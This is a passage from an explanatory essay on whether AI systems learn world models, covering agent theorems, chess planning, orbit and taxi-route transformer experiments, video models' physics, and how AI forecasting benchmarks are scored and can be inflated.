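Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time and certify those where the agent's choices are consistent with a low failure rate. For a certified transition with P = 0.8, δ = 0.1 and n = 100, their bound is about 0.026, less than half the original one. The failure rate accounts for 0.02 of this, which deeper goals don't reduce. The auditor must also know the true probability, or a good estimate of it, in advance, so the method can check an agent in a familiar test environment but can't discover how an unfamiliar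 environment works.

In a maze with 625 states, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and a sheet of paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent took nearly the best route to the key and the door, but it often got stuck in loops when its task was to write on the paper. Both tasks used the same agent and world model, so a single overall accuracy score for the model would not have predicted the difference.

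They also prove that behaviour can be misleading when the agent performs badly. Suppose the robot has only two moves and takes the route through the rooms, which succeeds with probability 0.64, even though the other route succeeds with probability 0.85. An observer who assumes the robot chose well might conclude that each move works 95% of the time, which would make the rooms the better route, with a 0.90 probability of success. The robot's behaviour fits this false model perfectly, but the robot might instead know the true probability and have planned badly.

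### What an agent has to remember

The theorems so far deal with one environment at a time. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that works in several environments without being told which one it is in.

Suppose the robot crosses a few rooms and comes to a fork. On a normal floor, the best choice is the route through the rooms, with a 0.896 chance of success. On a polished floor, it is the other route, with a chance of 0.85. The fork looks the same in both cases, so the robot can choose well only if it remembers whether it slipped on the way. Yamin and colleagues prove that an agent which does nearly as well as possible in both environments must have different memories at such a point. If the robot always reaches the fork and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, their formula becomes

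difference between memories ≥ 1 − 2ε / g

where ε is how far the robot's chance of success falls short of the best, and g is the smallest advantage of the right route over the wrong one. The difference is 0 if the robot has the same memories equally often on both floors, and 1 if it never has the same memory on both. Here g is 0.896 − 0.85 = 0.046, so a robot with a shortfall of 0.01 must have memories that differ by at least 0.57.

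This doesn't amount to a world model, because remembering the single word "slippery" would be enough to choose correctly, and that word contains neither 0.8 nor 0.6. Yamin and colleagues prove that an observer can approximately recover the transition function from the memory if the memory also contains enough information to value a range of bets about the next step. That condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, because someone who can correctly value every bet about the next step already knows the probabilities.

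### Why the theorem does not run backwards

These theorems show that an agent that succeeds at many goals has a world model, or at least some of the knowledge that a world model contains. People who see a better world model as a step towards general intelligence are making the reverse inference, which the theorems don't support.

A world model can still be evidence of general ability, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often narrow systems have one too. Suppose 10 of 100 systems are general, and all 10 contain an accurate world model. If 45 of the other 90 also contain one, a system with a world model has a 10/55 chance of being general, or about 18%. If five of the other 90 do, the chance is 10/15, or about 67%. Accurate models are common in narrow systems such as chess programs and flight simulators, so the lower figure seems closer to the truth.

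A large error is more informative. If the procedure gives an error above the bound, the agent cannot have the claimed failure rate at the claimed depth.

The best argument that a world model is enough for general ability is that an accurate one contains everything needed to find a good policy for any well-defined goal in its environment, without further experience. Richens and colleagues make this point themselves. It is correct, but it assumes a planner that can find the policy, which may be the hard part.

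### The rules of chess

The rules of chess are a perfect model of what each legal move does to the board, and a short program can apply them. But they don't include a way to choose a move. A beginner who has learned them correctly has the same model of the board as a grandmaster.

A planner that knows the rules of chess could in principle examine every possible continuation, but in 1950 Claude Shannon estimated that there are about 10^120 possible games. With 35 legal moves per position, looking ahead just ten moves, counting both players, produces about 2.8 × 10^15 sequences. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about a month. Good chess programs skip most of these sequences and estimate the value of a position without playing it out. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that, for chess extended to larger boards, the time any program needs to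 work out who can force a win grows exponentially with the size of the board.

DeepMind's AlphaZero shows that planning can improve greatly without a better simulator, and that the improvement can still be narrow. AlphaZero had the exact rules of chess from the start, so its simulator could not become more accurate, but at first it played at random. By playing against itself, it learned to judge positions and to decide which moves were worth examining, until it beat one of the strongest chess programs of the time. The trained network did not become generally intelligent, since DeepMind trained separate networks for chess, shogi and Go.

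A chess grandmaster predicts better than a beginner, for example by foreseeing that an attack will fail in eight moves, even though the failure follows from rules that both players know. The grandmaster is better at working out the consequences of the model, which is part of planning. If "a better world model" included every improvement of this kind, having one would be enough for good play, but only because the phrase would then include the skill it was supposed to explain.

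### Better forecasts without better control

A chess program can have a perfect model of the game. When an agent learns its model from experience, a more accurate model can lead to worse decisions. Nathan Lambert and colleagues named this problem *objective mismatch* in 2020. In model-based reinforcement learning, engineers usually train the model to predict the next state but then use it to collect rewards. Lambert and colleagues found that better one-step predictions did not always come with better control.

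For example, suppose two models each estimate a hundred transition probabilities, one of which is the chance that a door will open. Model A is wrong by 0.3 on the door and by 0.01 on the other ninety-nine, for an average error of about 0.013. Model B is wrong by 0.05 on all of them. The door opens half the time, while another route works 70% of the time. Model A estimates the door's chance of opening at 0.8, so its planner chooses the door and succeeds half the time. Model B estimates it at 0.55, so its planner takes the other route and succeeds 70% of the time.

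Planning makes the bad luck in this example more likely. A planner chooses whichever option looks best, which can lead it to options that look better than they are because its model overstates their chances of success.

A model can also be wrong about everything that doesn't affect the decision, such as the colour of the next room, and still support perfect choices. Christopher Grimm and colleagues described this in 2020 as *value equivalence*. Two models are equivalent for a set of policies and ways of valuing states if planning calculations with them give the same results. DeepMind's MuZero takes advantage of this by predicting only the quantities relevant to planning.

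Grimm and colleagues also showed that as the set of policies and values grows, fewer models remain equivalent, until only the true one is left. This fits well with the theorem about general agents, since a general agent's model has much less room for harmless errors than the model of an agent with a single task. Even then, an accurate model makes good decisions possible but does not guarantee them, as the chess example shows.

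### Agents with a perfect simulator

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (January 2026), Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues tested whether agents benefit from access to a simulator. They used nine models that process images and text, from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. The agents worked on four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, finding a place in a three-dimensional scene, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving Sokoban puzzles, in which a player pushes boxes to marked squares.

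For these tasks the simulator was an exact copy of the environment. An agent could try an action in the copy, see the result, and then decide what to do in the real environment. Qian and colleagues compared agents that had no information about the simulator with agents that could use it at any time.

| Model | Success without simulator | Success with simulator | Cases in which it used the simulator |
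|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.27 | 0.22 | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.36 | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.41 | 0.43 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.35 | 0.27 | over 99% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.42 | 0.38 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.40 | 0.34 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.37 | 0.33 | 22% |

Six of the nine models did worse on average with the simulator, one did the same, and the two GPT-5 models improved slightly. Llama-4-Maverick used the simulator almost every time, and its performance fell the most. When Qian and colleagues also tested agents instructed to simulate every action before taking it, performance fell more sharply.

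Qian and colleagues also tested the agents on four sets of questions about images, with a video generator called Wan2.1 as the simulator. Access to Wan2.1 made almost no difference to the scores, and GPT-5 never used it. Wan2.1 sometimes produced flawed images, so these results are weaker evidence about the agents than the results from the tasks with an exact copy.

Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o to help classify the cases and find out what went wrong. In the agent tasks, models often repeated actions or kept revising their plans without making progress. They also misread simulated results or lost track of the task. Agents that made more simulator calls tended to fail more, though this may be partly because agents make more calls on hard tasks.

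The language models could look ahead to see what each action would do, but they mostly failed to use this to make better choices. For a small grid puzzle, an ordinary search program could use the same copy to try sequences of moves until it found one that worked. The design of the test may account for some of the decline, however. In Qian and colleagues' procedure, simulated actions count towards the limit on steps, so an agent that simulates a lot has fewer real moves left.

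The results also cover a limited set of models. Qian and colleagues left out Claude and Gemini because of the cost, and tested nothing newer than GPT-5. With the simulator, GPT-5's success rate rose from 0.77 to 0.89 on the frozen lake and from 0.06 to 0.14 on Sokoban, so stronger models may get more out of a simulator. The agents had instructions and demonstrations but no training in when to use the simulator. Qian and colleagues propose reinforcement learning that rewards useful simulations and penalises repeated ones, which could improve the agents' planning without changing the simulator.

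## Whether accurate predictors learn the process behind their data

Qian and colleagues gave their agents a perfect simulator. Most systems have to learn one, often by training on prediction alone. That training might produce a model of the process behind the data, or only a good imitation of the data.

The history of astronomy has an example of each. Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses with the sun at one focus, and could predict their positions almost perfectly. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force that also explains tides and falling objects:

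F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Someone who knows only Kepler's ellipses can say where Mars will be next year but can't calculate the force on it.

### The orbit experiment

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the bodies' positions at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so each position became a pair of tokens. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next token. The transformer had 109 million parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens.

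The transformer's predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position in solar systems it had not seen. A program that predicted no movement could also score well on this measure, because a planet moves little in a week. But the transformer's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that program's when predicting one step ahead, and roughly 1,000 times smaller when predicting a hundred steps ahead.

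Vafa and colleagues then *fine-tuned* the transformer (trained it further on a small amount of data for a new task) to predict the force on each planet. For our solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the transformer predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then used a program to search for a formula that fit its answers. They repeated the search on five samples, which they called galaxies.

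| Source | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Newton | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Sample 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain distance. As a check, Vafa and colleagues gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that bases its outputs on the two most similar examples. The search recovered Newton's law from those outputs in all five samples.

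One possible objection is that the force on a planet depends on its mass, which nobody could work out from positions alone because it hardly affects the orbit. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two force values from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both masses affect the motion. This time the search returned m₁ / e^r, which is also wrong.

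They take the changing formulas as a sign that the transformer uses different rules of thumb for different parts of the data. This goes slightly beyond the evidence, because the same fine-tuned transformer produced all the answers, and a search program may fit odd and varying formulas to answers that are merely inaccurate. But the experiment does show that the transformer predicted orbits very accurately and still failed to generalize from a few examples of force as Newton's law requires.

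Vafa and colleagues also gave a small version of the task to three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a full orbit and the force at 10 of its 450 points, but was not told that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training data, so they may have failed because they did not recognise that it applied.

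### The inductive bias probe

The force test covers only one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues based a more general method on *inductive bias*, a learner's tendency to adopt a certain kind of rule when several fit a small amount of data. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that every successful learner has such a bias. A network that has learned how a world works should favour rules that depend on the true state of that world.

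Their *inductive bias probe* works as follows when the world has a finite number of states:

1. Choose a world model to test for, so that every input has a known true state.
2. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and make a small dataset of inputs with the labels of their states.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on this dataset and record its answers for other inputs.
4. Repeat with new random labels. Vafa and colleagues used 100 datasets of 100 examples each.
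5. Check how often two inputs in the same state get the same answer, and how often two inputs in different states get different answers.

Suppose a robot starts in the first of three rooms and the inputs are lists of its moves. "Right" and "right, stay" both leave it in room 2, while "right, right" and "right, right, stay" both leave it in room 3. After fine-tuning on four invented datasets, a network gives these answers:

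| Dataset | Right (room 2) | Right, stay (room 2) | Right, right (room 3) | Right, right, stay (room 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each of the four datasets has two pairs of inputs from the same room, and the answers agree for six of these eight pairs. They would agree for all eight if the network always based its answers only on the room. Each dataset also has four pairs from different rooms, and the answers differ for eight of these sixteen pairs. That is the best possible average result, because two random labels are equal half the time.

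Both measures are necessary. A network that always answered 1 would score perfectly on agreement but would never tell two rooms apart. One that guessed at random would separate the rooms as often as an ideal network but would agree within a room only half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 means no useful information.

In the orbit experiment, the true state consists of masses, relative positions and velocities, which vary continuously. The experiment measured how similar the transformer's answers were for each pair of inputs and compared these similarities with those from a method that worked from the true state. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

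They also applied the probe to two discrete worlds, a lattice and Othello. The lattice is a row of positions along which an agent moves left, moves right or stays. In Othello, two players place discs on an 8×8 board and turn over each other's discs. The networks learned from lists of moves, with no access to the board. Their top prediction was legal every time on the lattice and at least 99% of the time in Othello. The table gives the probe's results for a lattice with five positions and for Othello. "From scratch" means the network had no training on prediction before the invented datasets. LSTM is an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time, and Mamba-2 is a recent alternative to the transformer.

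| Network | Lattice, same state | Lattice, different states | Othello, same state | Othello, different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, from scratch | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on prediction | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, from scratch | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained on prediction | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, from scratch | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
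| Mamba-2, trained on prediction | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

On the lattice, learning to predict moves made all three networks more consistent within a state. In Othello, the transformer became no more consistent and got worse at separating different boards, apparently in part because it grouped boards by their legal moves. Its score for telling boards apart was 0.46 when both allowed the same next moves and 0.63 when they did not. A network that only has to predict a legal next move can often ignore the differences between boards that allow the same moves.

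Another result in the same paper is more favourable to prediction. Vafa and colleagues trained the networks on new questions about the Othello board, such as which colour had more discs on it. The transformer answered that question correctly 75% of the time when trained from scratch and 96% of the time when first trained on prediction. So it had learned something about the board from prediction that helped with a new task, even though its probe score didn't reflect this. Across five types of network, those with better probe scores tended to do better on the new questions, but the correlation ranged from 0.46 to 0.97 depending on the question and the measure. The probe is therefore useful for detecting whether a network generalises based on the true state, but a network with a low score may still have learned something about the world.

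### From Kepler to Newton

The transformer may have failed because it trained only on prediction, or because of how Vafa and colleagues set up the training. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) tested three changes to the set-up in *From Kepler to Newton*.

The first concerned the bins, because a transformer starts with unrelated representations for bins 3,500 and 3,501 and has to learn that they are neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that the best linear readout of the original transformer's bin representations explained only about 86% of the variation in the true coordinates. A circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clumps. A network can hardly compute a force that depends on distance without an accurate distance. Using fewer bins helped, and entering the coordinates as ordinary numbers removed the problem.

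With continuous coordinates, small errors accumulated until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off into space. Vafa and colleagues had tried continuous coordinates and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues' second change was to add random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to recover from its own errors. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins.

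The network still did not learn a Newtonian model. When the network could see the last 100 positions, a linear probe recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less well. The third change limited the network to the last two positions.

| Positions the network could see | Variation in force explained by the probe | Variation in ellipse dimensions explained by the probe |
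|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 90% | about 99.8% |
| 2 | about 99.9% | about 90% |

The reason lies in the mathematics of motion. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

If a planet's coordinate goes from 1.00 to 1.10 in one time step, it will reach 1.20 in the next if no force acts on the planet. With an acceleration of −0.5 and a time step of 0.2, it will reach 1.18. A network that has the last two positions needs only the acceleration to predict the next one, and the acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that has a hundred positions can also fit an ellipse to them and continue along it.

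The original failure was therefore at least partly a failure of the set-up, and training on prediction can produce a Newtonian representation. But Liu and colleagues chose a window of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. The networks with longer windows also predicted more accurately, since an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. An engineer selecting for accuracy would therefore have kept a Keplerian network. This is a problem for the argument from compression, which holds that a predictor with limited storage will learn the procedure behind its data, because an ellipse is also a compact procedure and correctly describes these orbits.

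The reply also rests on narrower evidence than the experiment it answers. In Liu and colleagues' data, the central body had the same pull in every orbit, whereas the star's mass varied tenfold in the original data. Two positions aren't enough to determine an unknown star's pull, so the same remedy would need at least a slightly longer window there. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes and did not fine-tune their network on a few forces to test whether it would extrapolate from them according to Newton's law.

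### What probes and interventions show in Othello

Researchers had already run into the limits of probes in work on Othello. In 2022 Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves and used probes to read the content of each square from its internal activity. They then changed that activity so that the probes' output matched a different board, and the transformer's predictions shifted towards the moves that were legal on that board.

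In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a simple linear probe could read the board if they labeled the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. A probe's success can therefore depend on how the researcher describes the state. A researcher who tried only black and white might have concluded that the network represented the board in a complicated way or not at all.

A successful probe shows that the network contains information about the board, but the network may never use it. An intervention such as Li and Hopkins's gives evidence that the network does use this information to choose moves. The inductive bias probe tests whether the network would also use it for a different task, which the other two methods don't show. The same game can supply evidence for both sides because a transformer can track the board well enough to name legal moves but fail to base a new rule on the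 board when it has to learn that rule from a hundred examples.

Whether a transformer learns the game also depends on the games it is trained on. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) retested two of the original Othello transformers in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games. Both did well on the older tests, which checked whether predicted moves were legal and whether a probe could read the board. But when the researchers replaced some of the chosen moves with other legal ones, the transformer trained on synthetic games continued almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Good players reach only a small share of the possible positions, so records of their games leave out most of the positions that a replaced move can produce.

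### A taxi driver without a map

A model can score well on a test of legal moves even if it has learned very little about the game. In an example from the same paper, two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, still names a legal move in over 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

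Vafa and colleagues looked for this problem in a more realistic setting. They turned taxi journeys in Manhattan into lists of directions, such as "north, north-east, east". Each list began with the journey's start and destination. The street network had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained separate transformers on shortest routes, routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and random walks.

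The first transformer produced the shortest possible route for 97% of new pairs of start and destination, and its next turn was almost always legal. Vafa and colleagues then applied a stricter test. Two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination also have the same legal continuations, so a model with a correct map should accept the same continuations after both. The researchers also introduced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with other legal turns chosen at random.

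| Training routes | Score for treating the same place alike (1 is perfect) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest after random changes | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The drop from 99% to 69% implies that the transformer failed on nearly all the routes that contained a detour, if the test routes were similar in length to the shortest routes in the training data. Those average about 40 tokens, so replacing 1% of turns would put a detour in only about a third of the routes.

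Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map implied by each transformer's routes. Even the map from the transformer trained on random walks had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Adding random errors at the same rate to correct routes gave a map much closer to Manhattan, so random errors would not explain the result. The researchers concluded that the transformers had incoherent world models.

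Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, reach a different conclusion about the transformer trained on random walks. They could identify the taxi's current position from the transformer's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they edited this activity to represent the taxi as next to its destination, the transformer usually chose the move that led there from the new position. The transformer also represented most of the streets. Its errors came mainly from losing track of the taxi's position, because it stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity and can confuse them on long, unusual journeys. Strengthening the signal for the true position raised the share of routes without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%.

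A driver with a good map who sometimes mistakes one corner for another will also trace impossible streets. Impossible streets in the drawing are therefore poor evidence that the map itself is wrong, and Beckmann and colleagues have the better explanation for this transformer. They agree that the map is weak in the transformer trained on shortest routes, where they could identify only 12.7% of intersections with the same accuracy. When they repeatedly forced that transformer away from its destination, it completed none of its journeys, while the one trained on random walks completed 63%.

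A transformer can find the shortest route without a good map. Beckmann and colleagues found that it had learned an internal signal for the direction of the destination. Heading towards the destination may be enough on most ordinary journeys in Manhattan, where the streets largely form a grid, but a diverted driver also needs to know which streets exist.

Vafa and colleagues saw a similar pattern in language models. GPT-4 solved all of their small puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues could be true. It scored 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. GPT-4 is now an old model, so this result is weak evidence about current ones.

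### Whether video models learn physical laws

Companies present some video models as simulators of the physical world, which makes the question more practical. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 310 million parameters on up to three million simple videos of balls moving steadily, colliding or falling. Each model received the first three frames of a video, which were enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest.

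For steady motion at speeds and sizes within the training range, the largest model's average error in speed was 0.012. This was nearly perfect, since the measuring method alone produced an error of 0.010. Outside the training range the error was 0.427, about 35 times as large, and neither more data nor a larger model reduced it. A model that had learned the simple law of steady motion would have kept the ball moving at the same speed.

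The models seemed to copy the most similar training case instead. After training on fast balls moving in both directions, a model could make a slow ball reverse direction. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model could turn a red square into a ball, because it gave colour more weight than shape when matching the new case to old ones.

Video models did much better on new combinations of familiar things. Kang and colleagues made videos with four objects chosen from eight, which gives 70 combinations, and used 60 for training and 10 for testing. When they increased the training videos from 600,000 to six million, the share of implausible test videos fell from 67% to 10%. More data can therefore make a video model useful in many new scenes without teaching it a law that holds outside the training range.

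Larger models fail in another way. *PhysWeep* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) tested three openly available video generators by requesting motion under particular physical conditions, such as a ball thrown under weak or strong gravity, and calculating the actual value from the path in the video. The same calculation applied to an ordinary simulator gave almost exactly the requested gravity. For two of the three generators, the request had no effect on the measured value. Each produced smooth, believable motion with one of a few wrong values, which depended on the *seed*, the random number that starts the generation process.

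Khanbayov and Kurban reject two explanations for this result, that the generators copy the nearest case and that they fall back on one standard value such as Earth's gravity. The result doesn't contradict Kang and colleagues, who trained their own models on a known range. The way the generators were prompted may also have contributed. In the gravity test that showed the effect most clearly, the generator received a picture and a written description, so it may have failed to connect the words with the motion. The scenes were also plain drawings, unlike most of the videos these generators learned from.

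*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) is a fairer test of video models. It fine-tunes six of them on videos of a hanging object shaken by an earthquake and gives them the shaking as numbers. The training rewards only accurate video, with no extra term for obeying physics. The models still learned a nonlinear law of motion, even though the nonlinear part made up only 0.74% of the squared movement in the training videos and they could have fitted the videos quite well without it. This is good evidence against the view that video models only copy appearances. Yet the same models failed to make the object swing when they started from a single frame, so, like the taxi transformer on a long journey, they could not always apply the law they had learned.

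Current commercial video models still do poorly on real scenes. In the Physics-IQ test, a model continues a film of a real physical event, and software compares the result with what happened. In *Physics-IQ Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the test, xAI's Grok Video scored 34.8 out of 100 and Cosmos3-N scored 29.1. Grok Video scored 52.7 for where in the picture things moved, but only 21.4 for where and when they moved combined. These scores mix knowledge of physics with skill at generating images, so a low score doesn't show whether a model has the wrong law or has the right law but loses track of an object. *Apple-π* (2026) reports that video models do worse when one law has to take over from another, as when a falling object hits something, and worse on real footage than on simulated scenes that obey the same laws.

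### Equal accuracy, different models

The two taxi transformers are the clearest case of equally accurate models that learned different things. Both choose a legal next turn almost every time, but one has a faithful map and the other encodes little more than direction. In the orbit experiments, the more accurate network was less Newtonian. An observer could not tell from a further fall in prediction error on ordinary journeys or orbits which kind of model was improving.

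Accuracy is more informative when the test includes situations where the candidate models make different predictions. Detours distinguish a navigator that uses a map from one that uses a compass. Adding a second star would distinguish a model that uses Newton's law from one that uses Kepler's ellipse, because the planet would no longer follow an ellipse. When researchers can't change the environment, they can use interventions and fine-tuning on small datasets for the same purpose.

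Finding the true process inside a network is evidence of only the first step towards general intelligence. Liu and colleagues' Newtonian network represents the force on a planet almost perfectly, but it can only continue an orbit.

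## What forecasting real events shows

The orbit and taxi networks predicted more of the process they had trained on. Questions about next month's election or oil price test a language model differently, because the answers do not exist when it trains. The model has to forecast from what it has learned and whatever news it can find.

### The Brier score

Most forecasting tests use the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

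Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Lower is better. Suppose Ana and Ben answer three questions:

| Question | Outcome | Ana's forecast | Ana's squared error | Ben's forecast | Ben's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the government win the election? | 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| Will oil pass $100? | 0 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Will the ceasefire last until June? | 1 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
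| **Average** | | | **0.097** | | **0.218** |

Ben was closer on two of the three questions, but his confident mistake about the ceasefire makes his score more than twice as bad as Ana's. Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

The score combines two skills. *Calibration* means that events given a probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time. *Discrimination* means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. If 30% of all events in a test happen, a forecaster who always says 30% has perfect calibration and no discrimination, and scores 0.21. A forecaster who says 60% for everything that happens and 40% for everything that doesn't has perfect discrimination and poor calibration, and scores 0.16. A simple statistical correction can often improve calibration afterwards but can't add discrimination, so discrimination is better evidence of what a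 forecaster knows.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which collects forecasts on open questions and scores them as the outcomes become known. Half of the questions are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the rest are dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. The human benchmark is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

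In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system came from the company Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large in the same direction would occur by chance 41% of the time. That figure was 16% and 15% for two xAI submissions and 14% for one from Google DeepMind. Members of the public had fallen behind earlier. Their median forecast ranked 22nd by October 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by the forecasting platform Metaculus.

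Cassi's entry combines language models with *scaffolding*, a program that breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters the results. Several models then make forecasts, and another reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability.

The comparison with people is indirect because the newest models answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters, so the Institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis with published code, Dominus (2026) counts 39 superforecasters, who answered once, in July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of the market questions and 521 of the dataset questions they answered had resolved. The Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

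### The Metaculus tournaments

Between January and April 2026, ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions for Metaculus, which combined each group's forecasts into a team forecast. On a scale where zero means equal performance, the bot team scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. It had scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, so it had almost closed the gap. The professionals still did better on 64% of the questions, and nine of the ten beat every individual bot.

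Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that on 5 September a bot won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other bots came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers and what Brent crude would cost. Jeffrey Liang, the winning bot's developer, estimated that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

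The Cup's human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, as Hindustan Times points out, so it is weaker evidence than the spring comparison that AI matches the best human forecasters. By November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* concluded that specialised AI forecasters equalled or beat top humans on traditional questions, and that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind the specialised ones.

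### What can inflate a score

**Leaked answers.** Many claims that AI had caught up with the best forecasters came from *backtests*, which ask a model about events that have already happened. Developers restrict the model's search to older pages, but a search engine may misdate a page that reveals the answer. Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't work either. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system that scored 0.0934 on 177 past questions, against 0.0952 for a human crowd (lower is better). The system won only after a statistical correction that was applied to its forecasts but not to the crowd's, and its advantage did not carry over to another set of questions. ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments avoid leaks because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are submitted.

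**Predictable questions.** If only 5% of events in a test happen, a forecaster who always says 5% gets a Brier score of 0.0475, far better than Ana's, without distinguishing between any two events. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had a market price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. ForecastBench allows for this by subtracting the market's squared error from each forecaster's. Dataset questions have a related weakness. The Institute acknowledges that they suit language models, which can quickly look up data and work out how often something happened in the past.

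**Copying the crowd.** ForecastBench gives most entrants the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. Dominus calculated the score an entrant would get by submitting that price unchanged. The figures are for August 2026 and use the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score) after adjusting for difficulty. A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always answers 50% scores 50.

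| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own basic models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

The basic models would have done better by copying the market price they were given. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly worse than that price. Cassi's system did better than one that copied the price, which suggests that it added information, as the superforecasters, who had also seen the price, did. A system that looked up the price on the due date and copied it could have scored only about 72.3.

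If 30 bots and 20 people of equal skill enter a contest, a bot will win 60% of the time. With 527 entries on ForecastBench, a few will beat the market by luck, and Dominus found that no entry's lead remained significant after correcting for the number of entries. Cassi's system and the superforecasters passed an uncorrected test, which is reasonable evidence because other people had singled them out before Dominus ran it. In its spring comparison, Metaculus avoided selecting bots for lucky results by choosing the ten bots based on how they did on other questions. Luck probably doesn't fully explain the Cup result, since Liang's bot was also leading a separate competition for AI systems.

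### Whether the forecasts agree with each other

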